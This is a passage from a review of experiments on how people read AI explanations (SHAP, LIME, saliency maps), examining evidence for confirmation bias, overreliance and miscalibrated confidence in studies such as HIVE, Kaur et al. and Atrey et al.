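*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) proposes a hypothesis that includes this missing measurement. A counsellor who assesses candidates has a mental model of which features matter. The paper predicts that if she sees the SHAP scores, she will be more confident in her assessment when those features overlap with the ones SHAP ranks highest. In its example, she believes a PhD leads to good performance. SHAP attributes one candidate's prediction to a PhD and another's to an online course certificate, so her confidence should rise more for the first candidate.

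It matters that the counsellor sees the scores, because she might be more confident about anyone with a PhD even without an explanation. Comparing the same overlap with and without SHAP removes that difference. A rise in confidence would still not prove bias. If she is right about PhDs, a model that relies on them is probably better, and she has good reason to trust it more. The rise is a problem when it is just as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

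### How explanations change beliefs about features

People can also learn from an explanation which features to attend to. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with laypeople who played an abstract investment game and real estate experts who estimated asking prices for real German flats. Participants decided on their own, with predictions alone, or with predictions and feature-based explanations, and they had a financial incentive to decide well. Separating the influence of an explanation from deference to the prediction requires comparing decisions made with predictions alone to those made with explained predictions.

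An earlier working-paper version of *Expl(AI)ned*, which used LIME, reports that explanations led users to change how much weight they gave to each piece of information, in line with what the explanations showed. Users' beliefs about which information was relevant also changed, but asymmetrically, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias.

Of the studies of feature-based explanations, this one comes closest to confirmation bias itself, because it deals with changes in belief and not only with ratings or final answers. Suppose one estate agent thinks that a balcony matters a lot and the number of rooms matters little, while a colleague believes the reverse. If each takes note of an explanation only when it agrees with what they already think, the same explanations will strengthen their opposite views.

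Some asymmetry in how people interpret explanations is sensible, though. Suppose LIME gives a flat's floor area almost no weight. An experienced agent could reasonably conclude that the model is poor and keep believing that floor area matters. She discounts the explanation because it conflicts with her prior belief, but that belief rests on years of sales. Calling this bias requires showing that she discounts the explanation more than the reliability of her own knowledge and of the model justifies. Both results also count against guessing and complete stubbornness, since people who guessed or refused to change their minds would not adjust their weights to match the explanations.

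### Whose answer wins

Researchers can record people's answers to a question before showing them a machine's answer, then count how often people end up with the machine's. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half used nine facts about a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and chose one of five professions for each. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction while thinking aloud. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores and eight with similar examples from the training data. The model was wrong about six of the 16 cases.

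The counts for the income task with LIME are the easiest to interpret because there were only two possible answers. People kept their earlier answer in 68 of the 73 decisions where it agreed with the model's. In the other 31 decisions, where the two answers conflicted, they switched to the model's answer 20 times (65%). The result was similar for the biographies, where people adopted the model's answer in 23 of the 35 decisions in which only the person or only the model had been right.

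In the recordings, abandoning a correct answer for the model's wrong one looks more like deference than confirmation bias. People did this eight times in the income task. In five of those cases, they said they had little idea themselves and would go with the machine. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable but had looked at only some of the features. With the biographies, it happened ten times. In four of those cases, people accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, so they can't have used the explanation as support.

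One participant saw a model predict "professor" but highlight medical words, which seem to favour "physician". The participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. People must read explanations this flexibly to draw opposite conclusions from the same one, but this participant fitted the explanation to the model's prediction rather than to a prior belief.

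Stronger opinions had the opposite effect. A participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored a prediction that contradicted that knowledge. When a firm opinion agreed with the prediction, people decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those who skipped the explanation would keep their conclusions without having read it in a biased way.

Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat their figures as exploratory, and there are other reasons for caution. Thinking aloud may make people more careful than usual. No participant saw a prediction without an explanation, so the counts don't show whether the LIME scores led people to defer to the model or whether the prediction alone would have. People may also have been least sure in the cases where they disagreed with the model, which would have made them easier to sway.

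### Advice that agrees or disagrees

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) controlled whether the machine agreed with each person. The experiment, on self-diagnosis, varied spoken advice and the voice that delivered it. It did not use feature highlighting, so it is evidence about how people combine a prior with a machine's opinion, and only indirect evidence about how they read a saliency map.

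The 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation that the researchers had written in advance, with a short reason that linked the diagnosis to the symptoms, and chose and rated their confidence again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four. In each set of four, two recommendations used a human-like voice and two used a mechanical one.

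Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the 324 cases where the advice contradicted them, and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. The voice had no detectable effect on this or any other measure, although participants clearly heard the voices as different.

The final answers in both experiments fall between the patterns that the simple accounts predict.

| Share of final answers that matched the machine's | When the person had agreed with it | When the person had disagreed with it |
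|---|---|---|
| Random guessing between two answers | 50% | 50% |
| Random guessing among three answers | 33% | 33% |
| Complete deference | 100% | 100% |
| Never changing one's mind | 100% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, income task with LIME | 93% | 65% |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | 99% | 46% |

Guessing doesn't fit the results of either experiment. People gave weight to both their own answer and the machine's, which is a sensible way to treat a second opinion. The shares alone don't show whether people gave too much weight to either.

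Röthlingshöfer and colleagues agree that automation bias alone could explain how often people changed their diagnosis. They base their case for confirmation bias on people's confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They argue that someone who weighed evidence evenly would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as they gained from agreement. They add that people took longer to decide after contradiction (6.0 seconds on average) than after agreement (2.7 seconds).

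The argument about confidence is weak, because the second rating was for whichever diagnosis the person ended with. Suppose someone gives 50% to her first choice and 25% to each of two alternatives, and believes that the machine is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two diagnoses. If the machine agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 82% by Bayes' rule. If it names an alternative, she should switch to that diagnosis and give it 61%. Her confidence goes up either way, by 32 points after agreement and 11 after contradiction.

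Suppose someone else has the same starting beliefs but thinks the machine is right only 45% of the time. If the machine agrees with him, his confidence should rise to 62%. If it contradicts him, he should keep his diagnosis, but his confidence should fall to 43%. A group with equal numbers of both kinds of people would gain about 22 points of confidence on average after agreement and 2 after contradiction, although nobody in it is biased. The participants showed a similar pattern. Those who switched became slightly more confident (up 0.24 points) and those who didn't became less confident (down 0.36), so the average change was near zero.

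Röthlingshöfer and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where people kept their diagnosis, and people were still more confident after agreement than after contradiction. Any reader who took the advice seriously would show that difference. Agreement also raised confidence more than contradiction lowered it, but the people who kept their diagnosis despite contradiction may have been those who trusted the machine least, so they aren't comparable with the people whose diagnosis it matched. The longer dec
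ision times don't settle the question either, since choosing between two conflicting answers takes time whether or not one is biased.

The confidence ratings rule out complete deference. A person who adopts whatever the machine recommends should be about equally confident whether the recommendation matches or contradicts their prior view, and the participants were not. Their prior view affected the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show that it affected how they judged the advice.

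The researchers wrote one reason for each diagnosis, so someone who had chosen a diagnosis and someone who had rejected it could hear identical words about the same symptoms. If both had rated how convincing the reason was, the experiment would have matched the capital punishment study, in which supporters and opponents rated the same reports. The ratings would still need careful interpretation, because the people who chose a diagnosis may have had better grounds for finding the reason convincing.

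### Holding the explanation fixed

None of the experiments by González, Chen, Pafla, Röthlingshöfer and their colleagues set people's expectations in advance and then showed them all the same feature-based explanation. González and colleagues varied how useful expectations were by switching models, which also changed the highlighting. Bauer and colleagues compared conditions that differed in the help people received, not in the expectations the researchers had set. The changes in belief that Bauer and colleagues found are the most direct evidence of confirmation bias, and the reactions and comments that Pafla and colleagues report are the least direct.

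One obstacle is that people bring their own expectations, so an experimenter who tells half the participants that a network relies on captions can't be sure they believe it. González and colleagues point to a way around this that other researchers have used for a different purpose. Those researchers wanted to stop prior knowledge from interfering, so they tested explanations on invented subjects, such as recommending recipes and medicines to aliens. People have no prior beliefs about alien medicine, so an experimenter could teach one group that a certain symptom matters and another group that it doesn't, check that each had learned it, and then show both groups the same explanation.

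## Confidence and accuracy when people judge AI predictions with explanations

The workers in the captioned-image experiment were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment had no comparison group without maps, so it is unclear whether the maps made them overconfident. In later experiments, researchers ask people for an answer before showing the explanation, or compare people who see an explanation with people who don't.

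### Three answers to each puzzle

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students puzzles that asked them to choose the missing panel of a grid of patterns from eight options. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then could revise both after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the AI was the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained its answer in writing. In the other, it was a network trained on such puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap. The researchers made each heatmap by blacking out small squares of the images one at a time and recording how much the network's score changed.

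| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after the explanation. The explanation could still have been useful if it had helped them reject wrong answers, but when the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing it.

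The rise in confidence is small, and the explanations may not have caused all of it. Every student saw an explanation at the last stage, so some of the rise could come from thinking about the same puzzle for a third time. A group that made a third attempt without an explanation would have shown how much. The figures also combine heatmaps with written explanations, so heatmaps alone may not have this effect.

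When the AI contradicted the students, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if their initial confidence had been 1, but only 36% of the time if it had been 5.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups and gave them ten hard puzzles. Students without an AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly, so a student who copied all its answers would have scored 60%.

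### Switching to right and wrong suggestions

An explanation may persuade people to give up right answers as well as wrong ones, and an average can hide these opposite effects. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) counted them separately in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Each of their 283 participants predicted from student records whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. After making a first choice, they saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student had mattered, shown as coloured highlighting in the table of data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

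Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% at the end, close to the AI's 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

| Who switched after a disagreement | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 34% | 48% |
| Text, no previous experience with AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Text, previous experience | 36.9% | 51.1% |
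| Bar chart, previous experience | 59.0% | 53.0% |

People new to AI found the text very persuasive, but it was almost useless for helping them tell good suggestions from bad. People with experience were more selective about the text, but the bar charts led them to accept wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones. The breakdown by experience is only descriptive.

Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as likely with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect. These multiples are odds ratios, so the probability of switching rose by less than they suggest. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, their odds of switching are 0.56. Multiplying by 6.5 gives odds of about 3.7, or a probability of 79%, which is a little more than double. The estimate for text is also very uncertain,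 with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

Some of the difference between formats could also come from a difference between the two systems behind the suggestions and scores. The groups with highlighting or no explanation saw suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance, with importance scores worked out to fit them. The groups with text or bar charts took part in a later round and saw a real model's suggestions with SHAP scores.

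Many participants barely looked at the explanations. In the later round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In each of these cases, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants also skipped explanations of predictions they already agreed with.

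### HIVE and its two tasks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, to compare four ways of explaining image classifiers. (Sunnie Kim, the first author, is not the Been Kim of the captioned-image experiment.) Two of the four produce heatmaps:

- Grad-CAM marks a region of the photograph that raised the score for a class.
- BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of the photograph for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmap shows the scores that go into the total.
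- ProtoPNet is a classifier that matches parts of the photograph with "prototypes", patches from its training pictures, and adds up the weighted similarities.
- ProtoTree looks for one prototype at a time and follows a branching path to a class, depending on which ones it finds.

The photographs showed either birds from 200 species or everyday categories from ImageNet, a large standard collection of images. Sunnie Kim's team hid the class names so participants couldn't use what they knew about birds or furniture instead of the explanation.

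In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
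| BagNet, everyday | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, people accepted 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was nearly the same for both. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird predictions, the average confidence rating was 2.9 for correct predictions and 2.8 for wrong ones.

Someone who accepts two-thirds of all predictions will accept about two-thirds of the correct ones, so a researcher who showed people only correct predictions (the first column) might well mistake this for evidence that the explanations work. In the distinction task, participants couldn't accept everything. They saw four possible classes for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct class. Trusting the machine didn't help them choose, because all four explanations came from the same machine.

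For the two heatmap methods, participants also said which class they thought the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

| | Found correct class, network right | Found correct class, network wrong | Found network's prediction, network right | Found network's prediction, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
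| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, everyday | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The best result, 71.2% for Grad-CAM and birds, is less encouraging than it looks because, when the network was right, its prediction was also the correct class. A participant could therefore succeed by picking the map that seemed most likely to belong to the network's prediction. When the network was wrong, about half of the participants' answers still identified its prediction, but only 26.4% identified the correct bird. The maps seem to have helped people identify the network's prediction, which they would normally know already, but not judge whether it was correct.

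With BagNet, participants only had to choose the reddest of the four maps to identify the network's prediction. They identified it about half the time when the network was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong about a bird. The maps for the leading classes presumably looked much the same, as the husky and flute maps did.

The methods also rank differently in the two tasks. Grad-CAM had one of the smallest differences for birds in the agreement task but the best score in the distinction task. People may be able to pick the most convincing of four maps without knowing how convincing a single map should be.

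### Confirmation bias or trust

Sunnie Kim and colleagues call participants' acceptance of wrong predictions confirmation bias. If the term means interpreting evidence to fit an earlier belief, their experiment is a poor test of it. The class names were hidden, so participants had nothing specific to believe about a photograph before they saw the prediction. The researchers also didn't record participants' expectations or give different groups different ones.

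General trust in image classifiers explains the results at least as well. Someone who thinks that classifiers are usually right will accept most predictions, including wrong ones, and so will someone who tends to answer "yes" when unsure. The agreement task can't show whether the explanations made participants more willing to accept predictions, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Sunnie Kim's team had good reason to leave that group out, since without class names or explanations, participants would have had no relevant information.

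Nickerson's definition does leave some room for the label, since it covers favouring a hypothesis that a person is only considering. The agreement task supplies a hypothesis, that the prediction is right, and evidence only for that hypothesis. Like Ana with her barn drawing, a participant could check whether the map looked reasonable for the prediction and stop there. Trust and one-sided checking would both produce high acceptance, but a meaningless explanation should help tell them apart. Someone who merely trusts the machine will accept the prediction just as readily, whereas someone who checks how well the explanation fits will sometimes notice that it doesn't.

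HIVE offers some evidence of overconfidence. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 on average before the task and 3.8 after it, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores. Several people said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

### Explanations with the information removed

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw each model's prediction for an example listing, its error, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. As a control, some participants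 saw charts whose bars were random numbers.

| Source of the bars | Shorter list of features | Longer list of features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Neither ridge nor lasso beat the random bars overall, although both are simple weighted sums, which researchers often consider easy to interpret without further help. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown random bars may have done better than chance by ignoring them and choosing the model with the smaller error on the example. That rule would have been right in five of ten cases with the shorter list and six of ten with the longer one, almost exactly the scores in the first row. Without the placebo group, readers might have taken the 60% score with the longer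 list as evidence that an explanation helped.

SHAP's 69.5% is a real improvement on the 60.2% for random bars, but the comparison wasn't quite fair to the simpler models. With the longer list, the New York and Los Angeles models that SHAP explained had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test data, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. With the shorter list, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so participants had hardly any difference to detect.

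In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public decided whether to accept a network's label for a photograph after seeing its confidence score. One group also saw a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture and uses no information from the classifier. Others saw maps from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the few pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Another group saw the three training photographs with the predicted label that were closest to the new one by the network's measure of similarity.

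| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, even though one was made without using the classifier. Participants did significantly better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. The photographs gave them something to compare, such as the blue and orange pattern of lorikeets, which the bird they were judging lacked. With dog breeds, which most people know less well, participants did significantly worse with either the similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with a confidence score alone.

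These percentages come from an unusual mixture of photographs. The network had misclassified two-thirds of them, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the dog groups. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. By that estimate, people with maps were correct up to 88.8% of the time on ImageNet, and people who saw only the confidence score were correct 84.8% of the time. A rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence score was correct 80.8% of the time.

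This is a fairly good result for heatmaps, but the map that ignored the classifier beat the rule by about as much as the others did. Part of the benefit may come from directing people to the main object, which a map can do without faithfully representing the network. With unaltered photographs of dogs, people did worse than the rule's 81.1% whether or not they saw maps, although seeing similar photographs raised their accuracy to 82.9%.

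### When people accept more of everything

An explanation that makes people agree with an AI more often will improve their accuracy if the AI is right more often than they are when the two disagree. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases. The person switches to the AI's answer in 40 of them without an explanation and in 60 with one, and is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right about 70 of the cases, the explanation gains the person 14 correct answers and loses them 6. If it is right about 30, the person gains 6 and loses 14. The explanation changes the person's accuracy in both scenarios without helping them recognise mistakes.

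Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested people who were advised by an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Deference to the AI could produce this overreliance without any confirmation bias. Nguyen and colleagues report that their participants also accepted more labels when they saw explanations, except for those whose map ignored the classifier, who rejected more.

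In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) designed their experiment so that agreeing with the model couldn't raise accuracy. They asked 480 people to predict what share of readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. They deliberately picked many comments the model had misclassified, so its predictions were correct only 37.5% of the time. Some participants saw the model's prediction, some saw the words it classified as toxic highlighted in red, and some saw both.

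| | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlighting only | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlighting | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlighting to the prediction changed accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. People agreed with the model about as often with highlighting (53.3%) as without it (53.5%), so explanations don't always increase acceptance. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Two other versions, one highlighting a single passage and one picking out words from a fixed list, did no better.

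Highlighting did change which mistakes people made. On its own, it led them to miss more toxic comments but wrongly label fewer harmless ones as toxic. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the red words and neglected the rest of the comment. The model usually highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants were less likely to question missing highlights than to dispute the words in red. As with the gap in the handwritten 3, they may have given too much weight to a blank area. Highlighting had a clear advantage in removing the extra time people needed to consider a prediction.

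### Tasks where explanations help

Müller's 2024 review found benefits from saliency maps, but also many results with no effect and some where maps made people perform worse. Benefits were more common for questions about the AI, such as what a network will predict, than for questions about the image, such as whether a bird is a cardinal. Maps usually helped with questions about the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and with questions about the image only when the prediction was right.

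Both patterns make sense. People tend to assume that a network is right, so they have the most to learn about its errors, as Yang and colleagues found. Someone trying to identify a bird, however, benefits from a map that highlights useful evidence, and if the network has misidentified the bird, its map may well highlight the wrong evidence.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that people who saw saliency maps learned about some of the image features that affected a network. They also predicted its output for new photographs better than people who had not seen maps, but they were still right only 60.7% of the time. People can learn that a network responds to a feature without knowing how much weight it will give that feature in the next picture.

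How much people learn from explanations also depends on what the network is doing. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2022) showed people examples of a network's predictions with maps of the image regions that influenced them, then had them predict its answers to new pictures without maps. The maps helped when a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, and when a classifier of leaves used details that most people wouldn't think of. They didn't help with a harder set of ImageNet categories. In the first two cases, people mostly needed to know which regions the network used. A map is much less useful when two classes differ in some property of the same region, because it highlights that region for both.

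The evidence about decisions is more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which feature-based explanations helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict patients' risk of low blood oxygen. Some of that improvement may come from people agreeing more often with a model that is more accurate than they are. Researchers can show that people have become better judges only by comparing their decisions when the model is right with their decisions when it is wrong.

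Cohen and colleagues made that comparison in a third experiment, with 80 students and ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right about six of the ten. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. With these explanations, students accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and gave the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). Explanations written by human experts raised scores less, to 55.5%.

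The LSAT explanations were arguments in words, not feature-based explanations, and the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all differed from the visual puzzles. It may also matter that the researchers asked Claude to justify the answer it thought best for each puzzle, but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option in the LSAT questions. A student who doubted ChatGPT-5's answer could therefore read its comments on the other options.

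## What happens when specialists read the explanations

Of the 68 saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed, at least 62% recruited laypeople. About six recruited specialists in the subject of the images, and about four recruited AI experts. Specialists have an advantage because they can often tell that a prediction is wrong without an explanation. A radiologist knows which shadows on a chest X-ray matter, but she can't tell from her training whether the network used those shadows or the hospital's label in the corner. An engineer may understand exactly how a saliency method works without knowing what a particular network has learned, and she usually looks at the map to find out.

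### Researchers and game-playing agents

Some researchers study agents, programs that learn by trial and error which moves earn points in a game. Their papers often show a saliency map of the screen alongside an account of what the agent was doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for such accounts and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighting to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. In the published list, 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper, so these proportions may reflect a few teams more than the whole field.

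Some of the claims are hard to test. In a racing game, the highlighting moved from the other cars to the counter showing how many were left to overtake, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another claim is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim.

Two claims about the game Breakout show how freely a reader can interpret highlighting. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score well by opening a tunnel through them and sending the ball to the top layers. For one agent, the highlighting was on the end of a finished tunnel, and the researchers concluded that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. For a second agent, the highlighting stayed on the upper part of the screen, where the agent had destroyed several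 bricks. The same researchers speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply hit wherever it had hit before. It seems a reader could swap the two interpretations without contradicting the highlighting.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested the tunnel story on an agent they had trained. They made a saliency map by blurring small areas of the screen and recording how the network's output changed. The gap in the bricks stood out on the map, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

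They first turned this into a testable claim. If the bricks stand out because the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there, then the same tunnel should stand out about as much anywhere else on the screen. They tested this in a version of the game that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. Blurring or greying out pixels instead would produce screens that could never occur in play, and a network's response to those may mean little.

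They then slid the wall of bricks sideways, and the highlighting on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the agent might have responded only to tunnels near the paddle, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern still didn't return. Neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the first map.

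The result rules out the general claim, but an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the screen might produce the same maps. The researchers also measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball, so they showed that the map was poor evidence for the story but did not show that the agent didn't aim.

In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent earned fewer points, by varying amounts, mostly because it died earlier, but the highlighting on the score changed over time in nearly the same way in each case. Someone who saw only the maps couldn't have told which changes hurt the agent's performance most.

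In their last case, they tested their own impression from watching the Amidar maps. They thought that enemies near the player stood out more, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby threats. They measured this over 1,000 frames, using maps made by masking one object at a time. The correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies, and it stayed within 0.07 of zero when they changed the enemies' positions. They conclude that observers are prone to seeing meaningless correlations.

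In the appendix, the correlation between an enemy's distance and how much it stood out in the maps made by blurring was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies did stand out a little more. The relationship mostly disappeared once the researchers moved the enemies. This suggests that an experienced reader can describe the maps correctly and still be wrong about why they look that way.

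Atrey and colleagues write that researchers' expectations "impose a strong bias" on such readings, but they infer this from the published claims. They didn't ask the researchers what they had expected or give two researchers the same map, so the survey can't show confirmation bias directly. It does show that specialists published readings they hadn't tested.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

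In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart of each curve shows exactly how the model uses that feature.

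The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants remarked on it, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

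Some specialists noticed the spike and explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test of average ages, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so the agreement was not evidence that the data were sound.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they rated the explanations no less reasonable and the model no less ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model above the midpoint for readiness.

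Their comments show how easily a knowledgeable reader can supply a reason. One participant with rearranged charts wrote that education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and white race indicated high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, with the correct charts, approved of the model for linking widowhood to higher income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit. People who know more about a subject can think of more such reasons.

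Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable (weak correlations of −0.17 and −0.27). Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But a person can correctly identify the third most important feature on a chart without knowing what the score measures. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score on the charts for single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart.

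Kaur and colleagues describe this as misuse and over-trust, which fits the evidence better than confirmation bias. They never recorded what participants believed beforehand, and nobody is likely to have expected 38-year-olds to be unusually rich. Participants seem to have trusted the chart first and looked for a reason afterwards. The researchers also warn that their notebooks and survey may not have been realistic enough, and that people might behave differently over months of use.

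### Accurate answers without the tools

In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy directly by asking 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. The practitioners had an average of 40 months' experience in machine learning. One group had an ordinary notebook, two groups had static charts, and two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google.

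Each question had five options, of which two were correct, two were wrong but tempting, and one was wrong and not tempting. One tempting answer matched something in the charts, and the other matched a common belief, such as that people who never married earn less. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, with the result of random choice for comparison.

| | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Other wrong answer | Minutes |
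|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 59.2% | 35.2% | 5.6% | 19.7 |
| Additive model charts | 44.2% | 45.8% | 10.0% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 38.4% | 19.2% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft dashboard | 40.9% | 44.5% | 14.5% | 3.3 |
| Google dashboard | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.5% | 4.6 |
| Random choice | 40% | 40% | 20% | – |

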